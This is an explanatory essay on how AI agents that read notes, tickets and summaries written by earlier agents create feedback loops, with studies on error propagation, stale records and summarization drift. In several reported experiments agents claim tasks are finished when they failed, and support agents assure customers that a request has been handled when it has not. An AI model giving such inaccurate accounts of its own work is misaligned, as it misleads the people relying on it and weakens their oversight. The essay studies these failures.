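# Feedback loops in organizations whose AI agents read what earlier agents wrote

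## How agents' outputs return as their inputs

An AI agent carries out a task over several steps for a person or organization, using tools such as a search engine, a database or an email account. Most current agents run on a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Many companies now let their agents write notes, tickets, customer records and decisions into the same files that later agents search when they start a new task. One agent's output then becomes another agent's input, which creates a feedback loop.

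The loop works even though the model does not change. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and in the cases considered here the weights stay fixed. Loops in which models are trained on machine-written text are a separate matter. The context, which is the text the model receives when it produces an output, does change. It includes instructions, the request, and any documents a search has found. An agent with a 30-day refund policy in its context will refuse a refund that the same model would grant with a 60-day policy.

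By default, most of this text is lost. According to *Using agent memory*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each session begins with a fresh context, and whatever the agent built up disappears at the end. A memory store removes that reset. The term covers any lasting collection that agents write to and later read from, such as a folder of notes, a wiki or a sales database. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on such systems by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines an always-on agent as one whose behavior depends on state accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt. An agent that runs once a day and reads yesterday's notes therefore qualifies, while one that runs nonstop but resets between requests does not. Checking that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorized is roughly enough to keep a resetting agent safe, but it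 covers only part of the system once old records can influence the next action.

### The loop in symbols

Let $M_t$ be the memory store before task number $t$, and $x_t$ the task. Then

$$C_t = R(M_t, x_t), \qquad e_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, C_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, e_t).$$

Here $R$ is retrieval, the search that selects which stored items enter the context $C_t$. The model $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, produces the output $e_t$, which may be a document or an action. $U$ updates the store with that output, a step called write-back, and the next task starts from the updated store $M_{t+1}$. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the loop in nearly this form, with further terms for the agent's goals and feedback from its surroundings.

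Substituting one line into the next gives

$$e_{t+1} = \pi_\theta\big(x_{t+1},\, R(U(M_t, e_t),\, x_{t+1})\big).$$

The expression for the later output now contains the earlier output $e_t$, while $\theta$ stays the same. Whether $e_t$ has any effect depends on $R$, because a record that no search returns has none. $U$ usually does more than append. Du notes that in a well-designed system it also summarizes, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes, and often a model does that work too. Because decisions determine what goes into the store and the store shapes decisions, Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream."

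### The routes back

An agent's output returns as its input most directly within a single task. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, a process called compaction summarizes the whole conversation and the agent continues from the summary. The agent is then working from a machine-written account of its own earlier work, even though no database is involved.

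Notes carry an agent's output from one session into the next. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model keeps a directory of files, and the system automatically adds an instruction to look there "before doing anything else" and to assume that its context may reset at any moment, losing any unrecorded progress. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a checklist of features, and that every later session start by reading them and end by updating the log. It also recommends counting a feature as complete only after an end-to-end test, which is sensible because the next session plans its work from the log.

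Other notes belong to a group. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes an agent, now in public beta, that works in a company's chat channels and saves facts on its own, including decisions made in the channel. If it records a decision in a public data-engineering channel, a colleague who asks a question in the analytics channel can get an answer based on that decision. Anyone in the channel can correct the memory, and Anthropic advises users to prune it, since entries only weeks old can describe an owner or a convention that has since changed.

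When many sessions write to the same store, it accumulates what Anthropic's *Dreams* calls "duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries." *Dreams* describes a remedy, still in research preview, in which a model reads the store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new, reorganized store and leaves the old one unchanged. Rewriting many records into fewer summaries, rules or lessons is called consolidation. It adds a step to the feedback loop, because later agents may then read one model's summary of what other models wrote.

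Much of what agents write reaches later agents through ordinary company records that people don't usually think of as memory. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes shared agents that file IT tickets, turn customer feedback into prioritized tickets and weekly summaries, and write risk reports on vendors. *Reimagining Enterprise RAG for Multi-Agent Systems* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at the IT company Cognizant in which seven agents read 241 code repositories and wrote several thousand documents setting out the business rules in the code. No such specification had existed before. Another agent searches those documents and the issue tracker to find the causes of software defects. Developers review its analyses, and the accepted ones go back into the issue tracker, where the agent can find them next time.

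Agents can use past decisions as precedent. At Linear, which makes software for tracking tickets, an engineer starts complex jobs by asking an agent why the team built a feature the way it did. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this systematic. For example, if human experts keep resolving the same mismatch between an invoice and its purchase order in the same way, the pattern becomes a candidate rule in a memory that all the company's agents share. Lowering the permitted deviation from 250 euros to 100 would then take one edit. A wrong threshold would spread just as easily, and the proposal requires people to decide what enters the shared memory.

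In the last route, agents' outputs return as inputs even when no agent writes a note. OpenAI's example agents include one that scores sales leads, drafts the follow-up emails and updates the customer database. The scores, the changed fields and the replies to the emails then become data for whoever analyzes sales next.

### How common this is

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the figure stayed at 22%. Knowledge management, the upkeep of what a company knows, ranks unexpectedly high among the uses of agents. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 11% of the survey's 1,719 respondents were scaling agents for it, one percentage point below IT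 and one above software engineering.

Agent-written records have grown even faster. According to a passage of Linear's data report quoted in *AI usage patterns in software teams*, an online discussion, AI created fewer than one in a thousand of the issues (tickets) in Linear two years ago, and teams now use it to write just under half of everything created there. Linear's customers are software teams, so the figure is weak evidence about other organizations, such as hospitals or insurers. Within Linear, use is also growing among people who aren't engineers. *How teams build* (Linear, 2026) reports that the share of sales and marketing users active on Linear's AI features rose from 5% to 18% between January and June 2026.

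Lasting memory is also becoming a default setting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* confirms that memory is on by default in Claude's free, Pro and Max plans. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active users of OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that 26.6% of users use skills, which are shareable instructions for complex workflows. None of these numbers measures the feedback loop directly, which would require counting how often an agent's context contains text that an earlier agent wrote. But they show that it is now ordinary for agents to write and to read.

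### One wrong note

Mistakes can enter or grow when an agent writes a record, when an agent rewrites old records, when the search step retrieves records, and when an agent acts. A hypothetical case passes through all four stages.

A wholesaler has a customer who has paid promptly for years. The wholesaler's system sends an invoice to a closed mailbox, and the bill goes unpaid for weeks. An agent chasing overdue invoices sees the due date but not the bounced email, and writes "late payer, possible credit risk" in the customer's file. The raw record of events still contains the bounce, but the note doesn't link to it.

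The note could pass both an automated check and a human review. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos et al., 2026) proposes that a store accept an update only if its facts remain logically consistent, but adds that consistency does not make a fact correct. The note would pass this check because a good payment history and a present credit risk can both be true. A human reviewer might approve it too. *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* (Sands, 2026) reports research by a team at the software company Atlassian in which reviewers were 22% less likely to catch flaws in drafts that AI had polished.

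A second agent reads the note while preparing a sales call and saves a briefing that mentions "some credit concerns." The customer has done nothing new, but the file now mentions credit twice. At the end of the month, a third agent condenses the file and writes "recurring credit concerns." Its summary omits the date, the single invoice, and the word "possible." Du calls this summarization drift. Each round of compression discards rare details, whether or not they matter.

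The fourth agent reviews payment terms. It searches for the customer's name and "credit." The summary matches that search well, but the payment ledger, a table of dates and amounts, hardly matches at all. So the ledger never enters the agent's context, and the agent cites the summary as account history. Ding and colleagues describe the same hazard, in which an old summary overrides fresh evidence because it ranks higher in the search. The agent may have nothing to indicate the error. At Cognizant, ordinary similarity search could return a nearly identical business rule from the wrong part of the system, and Agrawal and colleagues point out that such a result is well-formed, on topic and high-scoring.

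The fifth agent, which handles incoming orders, reads the review and demands payment in advance. No manager chose that policy for this customer, but every agent except the first did roughly what a hurried clerk would do with the same papers.

### Entrenchment and drift

Suppose the manager now finds the bounced email. Deleting one note would have fixed the error on the first day, but deleting it now would leave the briefing, the summary, the review and the prepayment demand in place. This is entrenchment, in which an error becomes harder to remove because later records repeat it, build on it or seem to confirm it.

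*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways an error carries forward. In error propagation, an agent retrieves the faulty record and uses it again. In error reproduction, a faulty rule shapes how agents do later work, and a model drawing lessons from that work writes the fault into a new rule. Deleting the original error ends propagation but leaves any rules already drawn from the affected work. Those rules can shape later work in turn, so a cleanup has to remove the derived rules too.

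Drift is gradual movement away from the original evidence or from what the principals intended. In the wholesaler's file, the description of a customer changed from having one late invoice to being a late payer, then to raising some concerns, then recurring concerns. No single step looks large. The response also changed, from reminding the customer about a bill to refusing credit.

Drift and entrenchment can occur separately. If twenty records copy a wrong delivery address word for word, the error is entrenched, but it has not drifted because the address is the same in every copy. A summary that has grown vague has drifted, but one edit can still repair it if it links to the log it came from and nobody has used it.

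The equations don't favor errors over truths, which is why companies want the loop. Had the manager recorded "invoice went to a closed mailbox, customer pays reliably," every later agent could have used that too. Du reports that in one benchmark of connected tasks spread over several sessions, replacing an agent that managed its memory with one that relied on a long context alone cut task completion from over 80% to about 45%. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the retailer Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in the legal software company Harvey's own tests with consolidation added. The last two figures come from customers and appear on a vendor's pages without baselines, so their sizes deserve caution. Improvement is plausible because the agents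 were saving things like workarounds for particular file types, where a wrong lesson tends to fail visibly the next time someone tries it. A wrong note about a customer's character may never be tested that way.

### What researchers have studied

A loop that spreads bad records along with good ones needs a way to find the bad ones and undo their effects. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on persistent agents by the stages of a record's life that each work covers, and a work could count under more than one stage.

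| Stage | Works (of 435) |
|---|---|
| Retrieving records | 269 |
| Writing them | 200 |
| Updating them | 127 |
| Auditing how agents used them | 88 |
| Validating them before use | 87 |
| Forgetting (deleting) them | 66 |
| Rolling back their effects | 27 |

The survey presents these figures as scoping estimates, not a census. Looking in the wrong places is unlikely to explain the low share of works on governance, because most of the search rounds targeted deletion, rollback and permissions. Those rounds made the collection more than four times larger but raised the governance share only from about a sixth to a third. The share of works that touched on auditing, forgetting or rollback grew from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, but none of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeds after a store has been corrupted, or what it costs.

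Commercial products are ahead of that literature in tracing and restoring records. Anthropic's managed memory keeps an audit log of which agent and session each entry came from, and developers can return a store to an earlier version. Rollback in Ding and colleagues' sense also requires reversing the decisions that a bad record caused. Restoring the wholesaler's file to its early-spring version would remove the note and the summary, but the customer would still be paying in advance.

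## Reused records: copied errors and outdated facts

The wholesaler's agents read a stored note as a fact about a customer. Agents also reuse stored records as worked examples. In the usual design each record is a pair $(q_i, e_i)$, where $q_i$ is a past task and $e_i$ is what the agent did about it. When a new task $q$ arrives, a separate model converts its text into a list of numbers $\phi(q)$, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the search can score each stored task by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

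$$\mathrm{sim}(q, q_i) = \frac{\phi(q)\cdot\phi(q_i)}{\lVert\phi(q)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(q_i)\rVert}.$$

The highest-scoring pairs enter the context along with the new task, and the model tends to handle it the way the earlier tasks were handled. The scoring formula doesn't include the result $e_i$, so a botched job is retrieved as readily as a good one if its task was just as similar to the new one.

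### Choosing what to store

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested different rules for saving records on three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, using four past examples. Another plans a car's path for the next three seconds, using one example. The third identifies types of attack in network traffic, using three. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records in memory and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

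The fixed rule added nothing to the memory, while a second rule saved every task and result. A third used a language model to filter what was saved. The fourth and strictest rule saved only results that matched the known correct answer, a check that stood in for a careful human reviewer.

| Rule for saving | Medical-record queries | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
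| Save everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Model as filter | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict filter | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything expanded the medical agent's memory from 100 records to 2,411 and left it less accurate than an agent that saved no new ones. The model filter helped the medical agent a lot, even though it crudely accepted any run in which the model had declared the task finished. On the driving task, a model judged each planned path against written criteria, but the agent still did worse than with the fixed memory.

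Xiong and colleagues call the underlying behavior experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the new output tends to resemble the retrieved output. For the medical agent, they measured output similarity with a tool for detecting plagiarized code. This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

A further comparison on the driving agent is more convincing. The researchers kept the retrieved examples for each task the same but replaced the agent's own stored paths with the correct ones, so any difference in success had to come from errors in the stored paths. The agent using its own paths did worse from the start. Under the save-everything rule and the model filter, the gap widened as tasks accumulated, as expected if errors propagate when an agent saves its flawed copies. Under the strict filter, the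 gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent overtook the version with error-free examples, which suggests that the correct path is not always the most useful example.

Deleting bad records later has the same difficulty as filtering: if the scores are inaccurate, good records will be thrown out along with bad ones. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that agents had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. Accuracy on medical queries rose from 38.9% to 42.7% when results were scored against known answers, but accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model did the scoring.

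### Newer models

Most of those runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Checks with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same trends, but those models are old too, and a better model might filter better.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) examines ReasoningBank, a memory system that draws short lessons from every run and uses a model to label each run a success or a failure. When Gemini 3 Flash did the shopping tasks, 52.9% of the runs labeled successful had actually failed. When GPT-5.4-mini did them, the figure was 59.5%. Later agents then read advice to repeat what had failed. The model also mislabeled successful runs, and 40.7% of the Gemini runs it labeled failures had succeeded.

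The main problem is that the judge sees only the agent's own account of the job and, in some setups, a snapshot of the final web page. It doesn't see the earlier pages, so it can't tell whether the agent found a price or made it up. A stronger judge shown the same material would lack the same evidence, and showing it everything could cost more than the task itself. Another system in the study, which saves code for reuse, stored a function that fills in refund requests and always gives the reason as "It broke after just three days of use."

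Memory systems also cost money. Hajimiri and colleagues gave agents without memory a few extra steps, at a roughly similar overall cost, and their average success rate was as high as or higher than with any of the three memory systems. With Gemini 3 Flash, the average was 44.8% without memory and between 39.3% and 41.0% with it.

Memory worked much better in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, where the store held raw records of earlier runs and their observed outcomes. Agents that retrieved these records beat agents without memory for each of three newer models in each of three simulated environments. For Gemma-4-31B, success on household tasks rose from 72.7% to 96.0%. Reliable outcomes probably explain part of the difference between the two studies, though the studies also differ in many other ways.

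Even a correct record can mislead an agent if the new task differs in an important way. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) started with 76 coding tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A manual search through failures under five memory systems found 115 in which a memory had visibly shaped the bad decision. Most often, agents applied a past solution that did not fit the new task, and they repeatedly did so after finding the right files.

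*STRATA* (2026) describes a more drastic case in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science, where the task was to find a living thing. An agent without memory could do this, but an agent using a memory system called Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal, followed it exactly and scored −100. According to *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), memories of how to check work can also give a coding agent false confidence, so that it relies on superficial checks and misses the actual requirements.

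### One planted error

It is hard to tell which record caused which failure in everyday runs, so for *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors themselves. Their assistant remembers conversations, including text and images, over many sessions. They picked questions it answered correctly and used a language model to edit the records behind those answers, either removing the needed value or replacing it with a plausible wrong one. They counted an edit only if the altered records alone no longer gave the right answer and other questions about the same part of the conversation could still be answered correctly.

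The dialogue then ran to its end, with new records merging into old ones as usual, and the assistant answered the question again. Because replaying a dialogue changes some answers by chance, each planted error had a control edit that altered the same records without changing the facts, for example by reordering their sentences.

By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the wrong values and 65% of the omissions were still in memory. Some errors disappeared because later merges can restore a correct fact. After a wrong value, the assistant answered 45% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 2% after the control edit. Of the incorrect answers that followed a wrong value, 97% quoted the altered record as evidence. After an omission, the assistant answered 28% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 3% for the control.

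A wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points over the control when the memory held no other evidence for the fact, but by only 10 points when other records or images still supplied it. Part of this difference comes from how the team sorted the cases, because they counted other evidence as available if the assistant still answered correctly just after the edit. But the protection lasted through the later merges, which makes sense because the model can compare the wrong record with a correct one. The correct record has to reach the model's context, though, and the wholesaler's payment ledger never did.

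Rereading the memory is a poor way to find such errors. When the model that had built the memory checked its own answers, without any hint that they were wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of the cases with a planted wrong value. In one of the omission cases, the original conversation mentioned a 20–40% saving in delivery time, and an edit to the memory replaced the figure with "a significant amount." The assistant repeated that phrase in its answer, and the model then judged the answer well supported because it matched the record.

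Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time. If every record contained the same wrong value, any check against the memory would pass. They conclude that finding the error would then probably require a signal from outside the memory.

### Records that were true when written

A filter on what agents save cannot stop a record from going out of date. An address, a price or a permission can change after one agent writes it down and before another reads it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from a puzzle game whose controls reverse between levels. All three runs of Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level. The log of the earlier level couldn't have exposed the mistake, because the direction was correct for that level. Two runs solved the problem by rewriting their scripts so that they had to set the direction each time. The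 third run only corrected the stored value, and it was wrong again one level later.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically with six recent models. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants under "attendees," as the calendar service requires. The service then renames the field "guests" without announcing the change. It still accepts requests that use "attendees" but ignores that field. On the next request, the agent writes "attendees" again, although the definition it was given lists "guests." It reports that the meeting is on the calendar, but the meeting has no participants.

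Other changes were not visible in the definition. For instance, a priority of 4 switched from lowest to highest, but the documentation gave only the range from 1 to 4. For these changes, agents succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, compared with 26% to 49% for agents with outdated experience. Agents reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation. Success fell with more practice, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

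Experienced agents had mostly stopped searching the documentation before acting; at most 6% did so, whether their experience was valid or not. In one run, the agent noticed that the definition no longer listed a field but used the field anyway, reasoning that the tool had accepted it before. *STALE* (2026), a set of 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with an old memory, likewise found that a model may recognize a memory as outdated and still not apply the update.

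Announcing the change raised success only from 46% to 50% with complete documentation. Instructing agents to read back the stored result and fix any mismatch raised it to 91%, and to 69% with incomplete documentation, but required more than twice as many model calls as agents with valid experience needed. Xu and colleagues also wrote a history containing such a check and gave it to agents. The agents copied the check along with the outdated call, and 88% succeeded. Experience-following can therefore spread good habits too, but a test that relies on hand-written memories may miss much of the problem.

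### When memory is worse than none

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, derive a condition for this. Suppose the search returns an outdated record with probability $\xi$, and the agent follows it with probability $\eta$. Compared with a store that has withdrawn the record, the error rate is higher by at least $\xi\eta$. Let $b$ be the benefit, relative to having no memory, of the records that are still valid. Memory does net harm when

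$$\xi\eta > b.$$

In Xu and colleagues' tests with incomplete documentation, the old call was always in the context, and every agent used the number with its old meaning on its first attempt.

Zhou and colleagues ran streams of 160 tasks in which the tool that works for a given kind of task changes partway through. After the full reversal, agents with a memory that only adds records had a success rate of 0.21, compared with 0.31 for agents with no memory. Agents whose memory replaced old records with new ones also had a success rate of 0.21. That memory saved a record only after a success, and an agent that keeps following outdated advice rarely succeeds, so it has few new records to save. The researchers propose TEPA, which counts each record's failures and stops retrieving the record once enough accumulate, but keeps it in an archive. Agents using TEPA had a success rate of 0.95. In a stream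 of changing user preferences, the success rate with add-only memory fell to 0.14, compared with 0.84 for no memory.

A fixed program made the choices in these streams, so the results show how a storage rule affects an agent that follows its records, not how often a language model would follow them. The remedy also requires knowing which records concern the same thing. The tests supplied that information, but a memory system has to work it out from a company's files.

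### Updates that miss the old entry

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested how well systems identify the current version of a fact, using 892 facts from Wikidata that changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. If a store holds both "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and the later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies," a question about Sagan's current team matches both about equally well. A plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

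Outdated versions of a fact can mislead a model even when the current version is listed first. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same first result for each of 468 questions, nearly always the current fact. One store had removed the older versions, and Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, answered 98% of questions correctly from its results. The other store still listed the older versions below the first result, and the same model answered 33% correctly. Showing the year of each statement closed the gap completely, so adding dates is a very easy remedy where a system keeps them and they are right.

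Murshed then ran three packages for agent memory (Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem) and a reimplementation of ERASE, a published method. The table gives the share of 150 questions that Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly from what each system returned. The last column gives the results when later statements used shortened names.

| System | Main fault | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | Keeps old and new versions side by side | 57% | 43% |
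| Mem0, older release | Labels a record as updated but leaves the old text | 72% | 50% |
| Mem0, newer release | No longer compares new facts with stored ones | 63% | 58% |
| Graphiti | Marks old facts invalid but returns them anyway | 59% | 43% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | Merges old and new values into one history | 61% | 41% |
| ERASE with Qwen2.5-14B | Deletes some facts that had not changed | 87% | 81% |
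| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | Misses old entries outside its search results | 98% | 81% |

Graphiti marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. When Murshed made the search respect them, correct answers rose from 59% to 89%. LangMem's fault depended on which model made the updates. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, 83% of answers were correct, well above the result with GLM-4.6.

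The drop for ERASE in the last column shows how even a capable model can leave an old entry in place. When a new statement arrives, ERASE retrieves the five nearest stored facts and asks a model whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. A statement about "Ebrard" may not bring up the older entry for "Marcelo Ebrard." If it doesn't, the model never sees the old entry, and both versions stay in the store. This search is part of the loop's update $U$, so an entry it misses survives however good the model is. Matching short names to full ones, both when saving a fact and when answering a question, recovered most of the loss in Murshed's wider tests. The comparison of packages is small and uses sentences built from templates, so the ranking matters less than the variety of failures.

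### Closer to a company's files

Most of these experiments use short tasks with known answers, because researchers need the answers to score the results. Agents at work also record judgments that have no answer key, such as why a deal fell through, so nobody can apply the strict filter to them. Many of the tests also leave out part of the loop. The facts in *StaleBench* come from Wikidata and the errors in *MemDoctor* come from the researchers, and neither test feeds the system's answers back into its memory.

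*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a company's conditions, although it too scores against a hidden set of correct rules. In its tests, one AI agent reads a simulated company's documents and chats, builds a customer-support agent from them, and updates it through a series of policy changes. At a simulated airline with more than 10,000 documents, some support agents searched the raw documents, where old policies sat beside new ones. Their success rate was 11 to 13 points lower on tickets governed by changed rules than on those governed by entirely new ones. The gap was 3 to 7 points for agents that worked from compiled notes, which the building agent rewrote at each stage.

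A few outdated versions of the rules did little harm. On one hotel-refund ticket, agents that held three or four of them passed all 14 attempts. But among tickets where the agent had every rule it needed, success fell from about seven in ten to about one in three once six or more outdated versions had accumulated. The agents with six or more may have differed in other ways too, so the outdated versions may not explain the whole drop.

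The clearest failure came after Devanathan and colleagues edited another simulated company's documents to remove the clause that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. The support agents should have left the team field alone or passed the ticket to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every one of these tickets. They sent the requests to a team named only in a note marked as no longer applicable, and assured the customers that the team had them.

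## What repeated summarizing does to a record

In the airline simulation, agents that worked from compiled notes coped better with changed rules than agents that searched the raw documents. Compiling records this way also keeps the store searchable. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system built at IBM, where agents often had to learn that some services return long lists one page at a time. If agents record that lesson after each of five tasks, a search returns five copies, which crowd out other lessons the agent may need more.

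A consolidating model decides which records in a batch belong together, then writes down what they have in common and when it applies. The new text usually replaces the old. Suppose the wholesaler's files show that one customer paid late because the invoice went to a closed mailbox, another because half the delivery was missing, and a third because it had run out of cash. A model could condense all three into "customers who pay late are a credit risk." That sentence merges unlike cases and drops the conditions that set them apart. If the files held only the third case, the same sentence would turn one event into a rule. Summarizing can also drop the limits on a permission. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) gives examples of cruder mistakes, in which one memory system stored the opposite of a stated fact, another left out every key fact, and a third recorded events that came only from example commands.

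Let $\phi$ be the rewriting step and $e_1, \dots, e_n$ the records. A model can consolidate them in a single pass, $S = \phi(e_1, \dots, e_n)$. But a working agent keeps producing new records, so many systems update the summary as they go:

$$S_t = \phi(S_{t-1}, e_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad S_3 = \phi(\phi(\phi(S_0, e_1), e_2), e_3).$$

By the third update, the content of $e_1$ has gone through three rewrites, and the model doing the third works only from what the second left of it. Compaction within one long task works the same way. *RECAP* (2026) describes each later summary as covering the previous summary and whatever has happened since. If every rewrite kept a given detail with probability 0.95, the detail would survive twenty rewrites with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Anything a model wrongly adds to $S_1$ also becomes source material for $S_2$.

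### Texts passed down a chain

In practice, losses are less even than in that calculation. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about a city's library renovations through a chain of 100 calls to the model Gemini 3 Flash. Each call received only the previous call's text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. They ran 100 such chains and tracked 26 facts.

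On average, 8.8 facts survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the text changed little. The name of the city renovating its libraries survived in every chain. Hedges, such as a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase," had a half-life of one step, so a reader at the end of the chain would probably not know that anyone had doubted the budget. Quotations and percentages lasted hardly longer.

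In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their assertiveness scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all had moved close to 4.4, so a guess and a firm finding ended up sounding alike. In further tests, people rated texts from such chains as more credible and polished than the originals but recalled fewer facts from them.

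The instruction to pass on the important parts invites cuts, so the researchers asked for some of this loss. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) used edits that should lose nothing, such as splitting a ledger into files by expense type and then merging them again. After 20 edits, the three best of 19 models had still corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. Python code was the exception, and most models returned it intact.

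### Nineteen solved puzzles

Missing details matter only if later agents need them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with puzzles in which an agent sees pairs of colored grids and writes a program that turns one into the other, for example by recoloring the largest shape. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory and had it draw lessons from them. Since the solutions contained no errors, any harm would have to come from consolidating them into lessons.

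When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, it solved 18 of the 19 puzzles. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved 10. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of failures, but in the body 54% is the share solved.)

Part of the drop from 19 comes from how Zhang and colleagues picked the puzzles, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail the next time by chance. In ten repeats of the experiment, agents with single-pass lessons averaged 70.0% and agents with step-by-step lessons 55.8%. The researchers also tested a wider set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of its attempts without memory. On these, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. Choosing puzzles by their no-memory results inflates the 58.5%, but it can't explain the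 fall between the first round and the tenth. After ten rounds, the model failed to solve 13 of the 33 puzzles in any of the ten runs.

In one run with 19 puzzles and ten rounds, the stored lessons shrank to a single recipe, which was to treat the largest shape as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the shapes inside. That was right for one kind of puzzle, but GPT-5.4 then applied it to a new puzzle where the task was only to erase every shape of one color, and failed all ten test grids. Without memory, the model passed all ten with an eight-line program.

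In another run, the smaller GPT-5-mini rewrote a lesson 50 times. The first version, about recoloring the largest shape, mentioned "max size." The last referred to "a derived per-object numeric attribute," so an agent reading it would no longer know what to measure. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 learn from failed attempts too, it wrote a rule for straightening letter-like shapes, although no puzzle involved any. They traced the rule to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs.

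Repeated rewriting can also let advice for a special case dominate a memory. In a simulated household, GPT-5-nano, a very small model, rewrote a set of lessons 200 times. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons opened with advice to light objects with the desk lamp, which mattered in only 8 of the 48 test tasks. An agent completed 22 tasks with these lessons, compared with 41 with the original set and 19 with no memory.

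### Which part of the update does the damage

Zhang and colleagues then changed what the model could see and do during an update. They tested GPT-5.4 on new puzzles of the same kinds after 400 updates, one puzzle at a time.

| What the agent received | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Lessons that each update could rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons that updates could only add to | 50.0% |
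| Lessons that updates could add or delete | 64.0% |
| Lessons written without sight of earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The correct solutions themselves | 76.6% |

The table doesn't quite support the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewrites alone raised the score by 6.8 points, no more than the standard deviation across repeated runs. Hiding the earlier lessons as well raised it by another 20. A model that sees its old lessons apparently fits new material to them. But hiding them keeps the model from recognizing duplicates, and with eight puzzles per update the stored lessons outgrew its context window. Larger updates were a simpler way to improve results. With rewriting allowed and 32 puzzles per update, the agent solved 59.0%, probably because the model could see more cases before deciding which belonged together.

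The original records did well outside the puzzles too. On household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 91.1% of the time with records of past runs, and between 57.1% and 75.3% with lessons distilled by three published methods. But on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, one of those methods beat the records for two of four models. In these comparisons, a model had condensed each run into prose once, separately from the other runs, so the records were not completely raw. Keeping cases separate may therefore matter as much as keeping their full text.

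A better model might manage its memory more sensibly. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their notes, including the option to leave them unchanged, and tested each model on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

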